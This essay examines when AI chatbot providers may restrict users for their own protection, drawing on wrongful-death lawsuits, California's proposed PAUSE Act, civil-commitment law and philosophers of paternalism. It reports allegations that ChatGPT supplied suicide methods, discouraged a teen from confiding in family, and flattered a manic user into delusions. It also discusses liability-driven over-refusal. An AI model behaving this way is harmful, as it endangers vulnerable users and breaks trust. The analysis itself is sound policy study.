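# When an AI provider may restrict a user's access for the user's own protection

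## What it means to restrict a user for their own protection

A protective restriction is a limit that a chatbot's provider, the company that runs it, sets mainly to protect a user from harm that may come from their own use of the chatbot. Anyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms, and the provider can later remove features, end a conversation or close the account. Providers have mainly used this power against people who broke their rules, but since 2025 they have faced growing demands to use it to protect users as well.

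Such limits matter most to people who rely on a chatbot for company. California law defines a companion chatbot, roughly, as an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. According to *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a proposed chatbot law, this definition covers general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Relying on a chatbot is not in itself an illness. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reviews research showing that users mostly know they are dealing with software, and that the chatbot often adds to their human relationships instead of replacing them, especially in times of stress or loss. A provider that cuts someone off may therefore be taking away something that helps them, so a protective restriction needs a justification.

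### Three reasons for limiting access

Providers limit access to punish misuse, to protect other people, or to protect the user. A provider punishes misuse when it closes the account of someone who used a chatbot to write fraudulent e-mails. It protects others when it restricts a user whose messages suggest violence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in 2025 after its systems flagged posts about guns; eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. A user who needs protection from their own use may have broken no rule and pose no threat to others.

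A provider that restricts a user as punishment has to show that the user did something wrong, and one that does so to protect third parties has to show a threat to them. A provider that restricts a user for their own protection has the much harder task of explaining why the user's judgement should not settle the matter.

In practice, the reasons for restricting a user overlap. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using its services for suicide or self-harm, so a person who turns to ChatGPT in despair can be in danger and in breach of the rules at once. Danger to oneself and danger to others are also hard to separate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sorted incidents that people have linked to chatbots into harm to self and harm to others, but several would fit both categories. The committee listed Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide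 in 2025, under harm to self, although Google's Gemini had allegedly sent him on "missions", one of which brought him, armed, to the brink of a mass attack. It listed Stein-Erik Soelberg under harm to others because he killed his mother, but he then killed himself.

California's proposed PAUSE Act, the bill the committee was analysing, uses a single trigger for both dangers: a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. That may be sensible in an emergency, when nobody has time to sort out motives. But a rule that looks easy to defend because it prevents violence can also create a power over people who endanger only themselves.

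A provider can remind a user to take a break, show a crisis line number, give a warning, or send an alert about time spent. It can refuse a topic, filter which characters a user may talk to, or switch off features such as memory. It can also allow conditional access, meaning continued use on terms such as a daily time limit or a named contact person. It can give parents controls over a child's account. Staff can read conversations that software has flagged, and Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI did this. A provider can alert relatives or the emergency services. It can end one conversation. If a user repeatedly states an intent to do harm, it can impose what the PAUSE Act calls a crisis interruption pause, in which the chatbot stops replying until a human moderator has reviewed the statements. It can suspend the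 user, which stops all use for a fixed or open-ended time, bar a whole age group from some kinds of chat, or close the account permanently. The same measure can burden some users more than others.

### Adam Raine and the lawsuits

The question became pressing after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, and legislation known as Adam's Law was later named after him.

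His parents' account of the months in between is still allegation. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, supplied information about methods of suicide, and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. They allege that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the weekly count rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. By their account, OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text. The last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk in OpenAI's own moderation tool. The parents present this as another failure, but it also suggests that the warning signs were less uniform than the total of 377 implies.

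The Raines want the court to order protective restrictions that would automatically end conversations when a user discusses self-harm or methods of suicide, and require reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI denies that it caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without enough context. It filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. OpenAI has also treated Adam's use of ChatGPT as a breach of its terms.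 TechSpot quoted the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as replying that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond when users talk about suicide. The parents allege that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed its model never to "change or quit the conversation" in these cases. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, before the suit, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* much the same, saying that the company had deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut such users off. The policy is defensible because a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take a sudden silence as rejection, but there is a clear case against it if the replies themselves are doing harm. One death, however terrible, cannot settle which policy is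 better for the other people who write to ChatGPT about suicide, in more than a million conversations a week by Fraser and colleagues' estimate.

More suits followed. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 of them. The plaintiffs' lawyers described eight of these in their motion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises those descriptions and notes that such a document is partisan. Five of the eight cases concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day, and four more individual suits were filed alongside theirs. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse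 the company of making unfounded safety claims. The harms the states cite include failing to discourage suicide and encouraging delusions. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

None of this amounts to a finding of fault. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal judge who let the suit over the Soelberg deaths go ahead in April 2026 ruled only that parallel state proceedings would not resolve all its claims. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families were still waiting in late 2026 to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. Fraser and colleagues write that the known incidents "do not establish general causality" between companion chatbots and extreme outcomes. They regard the incidents as warning events that reveal plausible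 ways serious harm could occur, and suspect that many more go unrecorded because coroners and clinicians rarely ask about chatbots. That seems about right. Lawsuits arise from the worst outcomes, so they leave out the conversations that helped someone through a crisis.

### The comparison with civil commitment

States have long faced a version of this problem in psychiatry. Civil commitment is legally ordered psychiatric detention or treatment, for purposes other than punishment, of a person who has not consented. Typically, a relative, doctor or police officer reports a concern, a clinician examines the person, and a hospital may then hold them for a short time (in California, up to 72 hours at first). To hold them longer, the hospital must meet further legal conditions, usually with some form of hearing. The law generally requires that the person have a mental disorder and meet another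 condition, such as being likely to harm themselves or others or being unable to meet their basic needs.

Restricting a user for their own protection resembles involuntary psychiatric care. In both cases, somebody with power overrides a person's wishes, at least partly for that person's benefit, because of a prediction about what will otherwise happen. For psychiatric care, courts and legislatures have argued for decades about how sure the decision-maker must be, who should decide, how long the measure may last and who checks it. Researchers have also studied what happened to the patients. Chatbot providers have little comparable law or research to draw on, so psychiatry's record, including its mistakes, is a reasonable place to start.

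The comparison with detaining a patient fits badly in places, most plainly because a suspended user keeps their physical freedom. They can still leave the house, see friends and telephone a doctor, while a detained patient may be able to do none of these freely. A provider might therefore act on weaker evidence than a hospital needs. How much weaker depends on what the user stands to lose, which could be a great deal for someone who has no one else to confide in.

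The constitutional guarantees that protect a psychiatric patient mostly bind governments. A private company can usually stop serving a customer under its contract, and no judge routinely reviews the decision. The company also has conflicting interests. More use can bring in more money, which is a reason to leave a troubled user alone, but a wave of lawsuits is a reason to remove anyone who seems likely to sue. A hospital that detains someone takes on a duty to care for them, but a provider that closes an account does not, unless some law or policy imposes one.

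A person whom one chatbot provider shuts out can open another account or try a rival product, possibly one with fewer safeguards. A restriction is therefore less coercive than detention on a locked ward, but also less likely to work. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI discovered that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account.

The last difference, which may matter most, is that a chatbot may have contributed to the user's crisis, whereas a psychiatric hospital does not normally cause the crisis it treats. Models tend to agree with users' beliefs and flatter them, a bias engineers call sycophancy, and this could be dangerous for someone who is becoming delusional. If the product is doing the harm, a restriction seems more like a bartender refusing to pour another drink than like detention. It also raises the question of why the company should shut out the customer before it has fixed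 the product. Fraser and colleagues separate "locks and blocks", which limit exposure to harmful output, from measures that change how a chatbot relates to its user. Civil commitment offers little guidance on the second kind because its rules concern what others may do to the patient.

### Adults, minors and two invented cases

Adam Raine's case is easier in one respect because he was 16, and rules for minors can go by age alone. Parents and lawmakers already make many decisions for children, and few people think a company must examine a 16-year-old's state of mind before limiting what he can do. When a provider knows that a user is a minor, California requires it to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for everyone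 under 18. The main difficulty is knowing who is a minor, but that may sometimes be easy. The Raines allege that ChatGPT had stored Adam's age in its memory.

By default, adults are entitled to make bad decisions, so a provider that steps in must identify a reason specific to the person or the moment. Three of the five people whose deaths appear in the plaintiffs' motion were adults. The order that the Raines seek for ending conversations grew out of a boy's death, but it would apply to users of every age. Two hypothetical cases, both about adults, show how much the problem can vary.

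In Case A, a woman tells a chatbot twice in three days that she wants to die, and she has told nobody else. If the provider's system classified both messages as credible, the PAUSE Act would require the provider to warn her after the first and pause her access after the second. The pause might move her to call a crisis line, but it might equally cut her off from the only place where she has been able to say she wants to die. There are real cases like hers. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported on a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death.

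In Case B, a man who is barely sleeping chats through the night. He is sure he has made a world-changing discovery and is spending his savings on it. He has said nothing about hurting himself or anyone else, so the PAUSE Act would not apply to him. In a *Wall Street Journal* report that the California committee cites, psychiatrists described dozens of patients much like him, who had delusions, often about scientific breakthroughs, after long exchanges with chatbots. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The provider in Case B has only the chats to go on. It cannot examine the man or call his sister, and it cannot tell for certain whether he is manic or having an unusually good week. He feels better than he has in years and would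 oppose any restriction.

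## Ethical arguments for and against protecting users from themselves

The best-known argument for leaving the man in Case B alone, as he wishes, comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may exercise power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. His own good "is not a sufficient warrant." Other people may reason with him or beg him to stop, but they may not compel him or make him suffer for carrying on. Mill meant this rule, now usually called the harm principle, to bind individuals and public opinion as well as governments, so it covers private providers too. He exempted children and anyone else who still needs others to look after them.

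A provider that says it closed an account to protect the user is claiming authority over his choices and owes him a justification. It could reply that closing an account compels nobody, and Mill did allow people to avoid someone whose conduct they dislike if they think that necessary for their own good. But a provider that relies on this argument is claiming to act for its own sake rather than the user's.

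### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill allowed some interference with people for their own protection. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by may warn him but must then let him cross, since only the man can judge whether he has a good enough reason. Mill made an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

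Unlike the passer-by, a provider is already exchanging messages with the user, so it nearly always has time to warn him, and it rarely knows for certain that harm will follow. Mill thought the state could require warning labels on poisons, because no buyer could want to be ignorant of what he is buying, and notices about the risks of long chatbot sessions seem just as acceptable. Stopping the user is harder to justify. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* points out that even where ignorance justifies interference, it justifies only a temporary restriction.

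Mill's exception for excitement or absorption could cover the man in Case B, who hardly sleeps and is staking his savings on his discovery. It could also cover a novelist close to a deadline, and Mill gave no method for telling the two apart.

### Whether the choice is the user's own

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished hard from soft paternalism. Hard paternalism protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism permits interference only when dangerous conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. Feinberg defended the soft version, though he doubted that it deserved to be called paternalism at all. His test was whether a choice was really the person's own, and a foolish choice could meet it.

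Feinberg listed defects that can make a choice less than voluntary: incompetence, for instance because of delusions; coercion or manipulation; ignorance or false belief; and temporarily distorting circumstances, such as fatigue, agitation, pain, intoxication or a "gripping mood, e.g. depression, mania." He pointed out that hardly any real choice is free of all of them, so he proposed that the graver, likelier and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. For example, anyone who sees a man pouring arsenic on his eggs should find out whether he knows what he is doing, though nobody needs to stop him from mistaking cherry jam for strawberry.

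Depression and mania are both on the list, but the test applies to one choice at a time, so neither condition alone shows that the users in the two cases cannot choose for themselves. Feinberg observed that a severe headache can cloud someone's consent to something complicated without spoiling their decision to take an aspirin. The woman in Case A may be in a similar position. If she is depressed, the depression may be distorting her wish to die, and because death is irreversible, that wish should have to pass a very strict test. Telling a chatbot about it is a different choice, and a fairly sensible one if she has nobody else to tell. *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, an article on the technology site Techdirt, quoted an anonymous user who credited ChatGPT with saving their life because they could say they were suicidal without anyone calling the police.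 One comment cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a suicidal person can have good reasons for wanting to keep talking.

A provider that pauses the woman's access interferes with her choice to talk but leaves her as free as before to act on her wish to die. To justify the pause on Feinberg's terms, the provider would need some reason to think that the conversation is making things worse or that the pause will bring her help.

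The man in Case B does worse on the test. He is exhausted and possibly manic, and his belief in the discovery may be false. The chatbot may also have encouraged that belief. Daily Citizen's *AI Chatbots Make It Easy for Users to Form Unhealthy Attachments* retells a *Wall Street Journal* report about Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old IT worker in Wisconsin who told ChatGPT his idea for faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT confirmed the theory and praised him as a scientist who would define a generation. He was later hospitalized twice with mania. A person who keeps chatting and spending because a product has misled him is mistaken about what he is choosing.

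Feinberg's first remedy for a mistake is to inform the person, so the provider should have the chatbot tell the man plainly what is wrong with his theory. If he understands and carries on, he may just be willing to take the risk, and Feinberg thought that people who prefer a reckless life are entitled to one. If he cannot take in the criticism at all, the case for limiting his use becomes much stronger.

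### What a provider can know

The best evidence would be whether the man is acting in character. His sister could probably tell, but the provider has, at most, his older chats. It can see that he writes at four in the morning, but not whether he slept all afternoon.

A provider cannot safely infer a user's beliefs from their messages. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that people often treat chatbots like characters in novels, knowingly engaging in make-believe. One example is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She does not believe that Leo is real, although she says his effects on her life are. A moderator who read only her messages to Leo might think she was deluded.

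Feinberg's later argument about suicide offers the provider a way around some of this ignorance, because it doesn't require a diagnosis before the provider acts. In a 1971 article reprinted in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he held that others must always presume a suicidal wish to be nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise. By 1986 he thought that people want to die for such varied reasons that an outsider can probably infer nothing from the intention alone about how voluntary it is. He instead justified intervention by the size and irreversibility of the harm.

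The permission is limited, though, because soft paternalism allows a temporary intervention to find something out. The moderator's review under the PAUSE Act may settle whether a user meant what she typed, but it is unlikely to settle whether she is thinking clearly, because somebody would have to talk to her to learn that. If nobody does, the pause may still help her, but Feinberg's argument does not support it.

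Feinberg was also wary of making people prove that they are fit to choose. Suppose the police stop a man from chopping off his hand. In 1971 Feinberg wanted a tribunal to find out whether the man was calm and competent, but already doubted that the man should have to prove it himself. By 1986 Feinberg was firmer and called such a demand "a dubious compliment" to the man's autonomy. By the same reasoning, a provider should not make users prove their sanity to get their accounts back.

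### What people would agree to in advance

Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism*, from around 1970, approached the problem through consent. Dworkin defined paternalism roughly as interference with a person's liberty for reasons that refer exclusively to that person's own good, and his examples included civil commitment to prevent self-injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a broader view that includes private conduct, such as a husband hiding sleeping pills from his depressed wife. A company's protective restriction is similar to that example.

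Dworkin argued that because people know their own weaknesses, it would be rational for them to take out "social insurance policies" by agreeing beforehand that others may restrain them in certain situations. He had in mind decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, decisions made under extreme pressure, and dangers that people know about but do not take seriously, as is the case with many smokers. He doubted that rational people would accept an absolute ban on suicide, but he expected them to accept an enforced waiting period. He also imagined a board that would have to meet and talk with anyone planning suicide but could not refuse permission.

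The same test can apply to chatbots. Someone who does not know whether they will ever be suicidal could reasonably accept a short pause during which a trained person contacts them. They seem less likely to accept an open-ended suspension that comes with no help, since they might turn out to have no one else to confide in. People who have had a manic episode might welcome limits on night-time use, and could set those limits themselves while well.

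Dworkin saw that people can use this kind of reasoning to pass off their own values as what any rational person would accept. His own discussion of seat belts is an example. He was inclined to call a driver irrational for thinking that the inconvenience of a belt outweighed the risk of injury. A provider could say the same of a woman who spends six hours a day with a companion chatbot, when she may simply value its company more than the provider's staff do. Feinberg also thought it unreasonable to go without a belt, but he denied that this made the choice any less voluntary.

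Dworkin added that the importance of the restricted activity matters. Wearing a seat belt barely affects driving, but a ban on mountaineering can take away something central to a person's life. A reminder to take a break is like the seat belt, while closing the account of someone who relies on an AI companion is closer to the ban.

He also expected rational people to distrust whoever held the power to restrain them. He therefore put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and required them to choose an alternative that does not restrict liberty wherever one exists, even at great expense. He was thinking of legislators, but people would have at least as much reason to distrust a company that stands to gain or lose money from the decision. Clicking to accept the company's terms of service does not show that they would trust it.

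### The company that built the bridge

Someone who helps to create a danger owes more to the people it threatens than a stranger does. An AI provider whose product endangers a user therefore owes that user more than Mill's passer-by, who did not build the bridge, owes the person crossing it. The privacy group EPIC (2026) uses this idea to argue for regulation, comparing a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails in a crash.

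Voinea and colleagues develop the argument by asking how much control the maker keeps. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men. A novelist's text is fixed, however, whereas game developers can issue updates and watch how people play. AI companies have less control over each story, because the user helps to write it, but they can still set the chatbot's initial personality, put topics off limits, monitor use and change the product after release. Voinea and colleagues conclude that these companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to broadly foreseeable harm, even though they cannot control every output.

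That conclusion seems right, but it does not establish a right to exclude the user. A manufacturer that discovers a faulty airbag recalls the car rather than banning the driver. If a chatbot keeps telling a manic man that he is a genius, the obvious duty is to stop it from doing so. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services, in its *Supplementary Report* (2026), similarly advised legislators to target design features rather than content and to leave room for users' preferences.

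Feinberg's account of consent gives another reason to change the product before restricting the user. Under the harm principle, one person may not endanger another without genuine consent, and a user who does not know that a chatbot tends to flatter him has not consented to that risk. The provider can therefore justify fixing the flattery without the paternalist argument it would need to justify cutting off his access.

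Fixing the product does not always protect the user. Engineers may need weeks to correct a fault that could hurt someone tonight. Some harm also comes from use itself, since even an honest chatbot can keep a manic person awake. And a fix changes the product for everyone, including people who were using it safely, while a restriction affects one person. A temporary restriction may be the better choice in such cases, but a company that helped cause the problem should also help the user.

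### Money on both sides

Few companies could meet the part of Dworkin's definition that requires reasons referring exclusively to the person's own good. Mill noticed a similar problem with alcohol sellers, who profited from drunkenness. He called that interest "a real evil" that justified the state in demanding guarantees from them, but he did not think it justified prohibition, because people who drank sensibly needed the same sellers. A provider that earns more from longer use has the same motive to leave a troubled customer alone, though the motive is weaker where customers pay a flat fee.

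The Techdirt article *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicted that fear of liability under a recent California law would lead companies to have their chatbots answer any hint of distress with a crisis-line number or end the conversation. Either response could protect the company whether or not it helped the user.

These pressures probably fall on different people, so they don't cancel out. The woman in Case A has typed words that a lawyer would later quote, so the company has a strong reason to end the conversation, even if talking is doing her good. It has little reason to intervene with the man in Case B, a devoted customer who has said nothing alarming, even if the chatbot is reinforcing his delusion. A provider that followed only its own interests would tend to restrict the wrong person, which is a good reason to make it record why it acted and let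 somebody outside the company check.

### Treating adults as adults

Civil libertarians object to protecting users from themselves at all. *The case for treating adults as adults*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that if the lawsuits over psychological harm succeed, developers will have to treat every adult as if they were on suicide watch. FIRE regards chatbots as tools of expression, like the printing press, and holds that adulthood presumes a capacity for judgement that includes "the freedom to err."

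Some users would lose a great deal if a provider restricted their access. The Cato Institute's *No, We Shouldn’t Ban AI Chatbots* cites at least 30 users of the companion app Replika who said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Cato concedes that these are anecdotes, and they don't show how many other users the app harmed. But they make it hard to treat access as a luxury that a company may withdraw whenever it is uneasy.

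FIRE addresses its argument to courts and legislatures, however, and the argument gives users little protection against the provider. FIRE holds that developers as well as users have free-speech rights at stake, so on its view a company that decides what its chatbot will say, and to whom, may be exercising its own right. Users who want protection from the company need an ethical argument or a different law.

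The usual reply to FIRE is that its argument assumes the capacity that is in doubt. Mill himself limited his principle to people with mature faculties and made an exception for delirium. The reply is correct, but it gives a provider only limited grounds for restricting access. Hawkins (2023) explains that in medicine, patients with decision-making capacity can usually make even decisions that everyone else thinks unwise, while somebody else decides for patients who lack it. Because so much depends on whether a patient has capacity, doctors are expected to assess each patient individually. A diagnosis of depression is not enough to establish incapacity, and a score from a provider's classifier is even weaker evidence. The presumption that adults can decide for themselves therefore holds until the provider has some evidence about the particular user and decision.

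### Helping users to decide

Many disability-rights advocates argue, with support from a United Nations treaty, that when someone has trouble making a decision, others should help them make it rather than make it for them. A chatbot could do some of this. It could slow the man in Case B down by asking what evidence would make him give up on his discovery, and suggest that he show his figures to somebody he trusts before he spends any more.

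Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how users feel about AI systems that support their own thinking and those that take decisions away from them. They gathered accounts of 45 people with cognitive impairment, aged 60 or over, who used AI systems for health, memory training or company. They interviewed 31 directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. One man who had lost his medicine found it after an app prompted his memory by asking whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before. A man who tried to change the time of a reminder could not do so alone, because the app required a second person's face to approve the change.

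Almost everyone with mild impairment experienced some conflict between safety and autonomy. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," said one man whose system kept telling him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. Doctors and relatives tended to value the same safeguards because they reduced risk. Support could also be oppressive, as when the man with the reminder complained that constant questions wore him out. But some people were content with limits, including one man with moderate impairment who said that restricted information would once have made him angry but now suited him well.

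The interviews show how protective measures felt, but cannot show whether they prevented harm. Lasting cognitive impairment also differs from a depressive or manic episode, which may pass. Still, the finding that people with severe impairment seldom objected to restrictions is relevant to AI providers. Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of success, since some may no longer have been able to recognise or express a problem. A provider should be just as wary of silence from suspended users, because they have lost the chat window in which they might have complained.

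Support cannot replace every restriction, because people can refuse it. The man in Case B may dismiss each question as jealousy and keep spending, and then someone has to decide whether to overrule him.

### What the arguments require of a provider

Hard paternalism gives a provider very little authority over adults. If a user understands how a chatbot is affecting him and prefers to continue, the provider may argue with him and send him reminders that he cannot switch off, but it has no right to block his access because it disapproves of how he spends his time.

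Soft paternalism is defensible despite the objections, but only under demanding conditions. The provider needs evidence that casts doubt on this user's choice, and some reason to think that continued use is contributing to a serious harm. It should first have tried warnings, help with the decision and changes to its own product, unless the danger leaves no time. Any limit it then imposes should last only while somebody is using the time to learn more or to get the user help, and the provider should bear the burden of justifying it.

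In Case A, this suggests keeping the conversation open, as long as the chatbot's replies are safe, while urging the woman to accept contact with a trained person. A brief pause would be defensible if that person were ready to reach her during it, or if the chatbot's replies had become dangerous. In Case B, the provider should first stop the chatbot from flattering the man. If he keeps chatting through the night after the chatbot has stopped praising him and told him why his theory fails, the provider could reasonably set a night-time limit and offer him someone to talk to. The case for closing his account is much weaker, because he might remain just as manic and the provider would have no way to find out.

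## The legal grounds for involuntary intervention, and how they carry over

Judges and legislators have long had to decide when a state may overrule someone like the man in Case B. Most commitment laws require danger to oneself or others (the dangerousness criterion) or an inability to meet one's own basic needs (grave disability). Under a separate body of law, intervention depends instead on the person's decision-making capacity.

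### Danger

In October 1971 two police officers picked up Alberta Lessard outside her home in West Allis, Wisconsin, and took her to a mental health centre. A judge extended her detention several times without telling her. He then committed her for 30 more days, giving no reason except that she was "mentally ill." The evidence that she had attempted suicide was hearsay, and a hospital psychiatrist testified that she was not currently suicidal. She had also offered to accept outpatient treatment.

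In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal district court in Wisconsin declared Alberta Lessard's commitment invalid. It held that the state must prove an "extreme likelihood" that the person, if left free, would do immediate harm to themselves or others. The state had to base this prediction on a recent overt act, attempt or threat to do substantial harm.

A man with heart disease may refuse to go into hospital even if everyone thinks he would benefit. The court thought a mentally ill person should have the same choice unless the state could prove that the illness left them unable to make it. It added that refusing could be rational, since someone might lose their job or driving licence because of a stay in a mental hospital.

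In *Dying with Their Rights On* (1974), the Wisconsin psychiatrist Darold Treffert objected that rules like these let patients die in the name of liberty. Hoffman, who taught psychiatry and law at the University of Virginia, retells one of Treffert's examples. Two women, Angela and Rene, stood for hours on a busy street corner, staring silently at each other. Police consulted local lawyers, who said neither woman met the test of imminent danger. About thirty hours later the women apparently carried out a suicide pact, and Rene died.

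A few anecdotes cannot show how often this happened, and they leave out the people whom a looser rule would have confined unnecessarily. But they expose a weakness in the *Lessard* test, because a person can be in great danger without having done or threatened anything. Courts have not agreed that the Constitution requires a recent act. The Supreme Court twice set the *Lessard* judgment aside before the district court reinstated it in 1976, according to the Treatment Advocacy Center's summary. In *United States ex rel. Mathew v. Nelson* (1978), a federal court in Illinois declined to strike down a state law that did not require a recent act.

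The Supreme Court set a lower but firmer limit on confinement. Kenneth Donaldson spent nearly 15 years in a Florida state hospital after his father reported that he had delusions. He had never been suicidal or dangerous, and he had supported himself for some 14 years before that. A halfway house offered to take him, and an old classmate asked four times to look after him, but the superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, refused to release him. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Court held unanimously that a state may not confine, "without more," a nondangerous person who can survive safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. It said that mental illness did not disqualify anyone from "preferring his home to the comforts of an institution," and that even a justified confinement had to end once the reason for it no longer existed.

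The words "without more" left open whether a state may confine a harmless person in order to treat them. The Court did not have to decide this because Donaldson's hospital had given him only custody, which O'Connor described as "milieu therapy."

### Inability to live safely

The Supreme Court noted in *O'Connor* that people who pose no risk of suicide can still be dangerous to themselves if they are "helpless to avoid the hazards of freedom" even with help from others. Grave disability applies to largely the same cases.

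In California, a police officer or authorised clinician may have someone held for up to 72 hours if there is probable cause to believe that, because of a mental disorder, the person is a danger to themselves or others or is gravely disabled. For decades, grave disability essentially meant being unable to provide one's own food, clothing or shelter. A 2023 law, Senate Bill 43, added personal safety and necessary medical care, and extended the definition to people whose only disorder is a severe addiction. Counties could delay the change until January 2026, so it now applies throughout the state. Its supporters wanted to reach people who could find a meal and a tent but were visibly deteriorating. Disability-rights groups feared that the police would use it to clear homeless people off the streets.

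Grave disability would be a poor ground for a provider to act on, since chats rarely show whether a user has food at home. The phrase "personal safety" is also so broad that a company could apply it to almost anyone who chats through the night and neglects housework.

### Medical evidence and serious harm

Under European human rights law, detaining someone on mental health grounds depends first on proof of a disorder. In 1968 the mayor of Amersfoort, in the Netherlands, ordered Frits Winterwerp into a psychiatric hospital after he stole documents from a registry office and police found him lying naked in a cell. Courts repeatedly renewed his detention. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that, except in an emergency, a state may detain someone as mentally ill only if objective medical evidence reliably shows a true mental disorder. The disorder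 must be serious enough to warrant confinement, and the confinement may last only as long as the disorder does. A state may not detain someone merely because their views or habits deviate from society's norms.

Winterwerp's medical records contain an episode very like Case B. He had taken the family savings abroad to pursue schemes described in the records as fanciful, and was soon penniless, without realising what he had done to his wife and children. The Court found that his detention met its test, but it had years of medical records to rely on. It also accepted that the authorities could act first in an emergency, though it felt "some hesitation" about an emergency detention that lasted six weeks.

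England and Wales are moving towards a stricter test of harm. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, professionals may detain a patient for assessment if the disorder warrants it and the patient ought to be detained for their own health or safety or to protect others. The Mental Health Act 2025 will require a risk of "serious harm" to the patient or someone else, and will allow detention only if it is justified given the "nature, degree and likelihood of the harm." Neither Act requires the harm to be immediate or the patient to have done anything recently. For longer detention, the 2025 Act will also require treatment with a reasonable prospect of relieving the disorder or stopping it getting worse.

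These new grounds are not yet in force. The Act became law on December 18, 2025, but the sections that began in February 2026 deal with moving people held elsewhere into hospital and with patients on conditional discharge, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*. Two more began in April, one on human rights in private care and one on reviewing the duty to report incidents (Mental Health Law Online, 2026). Camden Council, in London, tells its staff to keep using the 1983 Act and not to expect substantial changes before 2027. Implementing the whole Act may take ten years (Dalley, Woods and Crackett, 2026, *Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*).

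### Capacity instead of danger

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which also applies in England and Wales, instead presumes that everyone can make their own decisions. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. An assessor must judge capacity separately for each decision, after giving the person all practicable help to make it. An unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity.

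This functional test and the dangerousness criterion can lead to opposite decisions. If a patient with capacity refuses a life-saving blood transfusion, her doctors must respect the refusal, even though her life is in danger. But under the Mental Health Act, doctors can detain and treat a mentally ill patient who fully understands what he is refusing.

The 2025 reforms will narrow this gap but not close it. When a detained patient with capacity refuses medication, an independent doctor will have to certify that there is a "compelling reason" to give it. But the *Mental Health Act 2025* defines that phrase broadly enough to cover any case in which no suitable alternative exists or the patient has refused them all. Patients with capacity will therefore be able to choose among suitable treatments, but not always to refuse all of them.

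Capacity is the better starting point for a provider, because it corresponds to soft paternalism. A test of danger alone would let a company overrule people who know what they are doing. Incapacity is not enough by itself either, since a confused user asking for soup recipes needs no protection. A provider should therefore need both evidence of danger and some reason to doubt the user's capacity.

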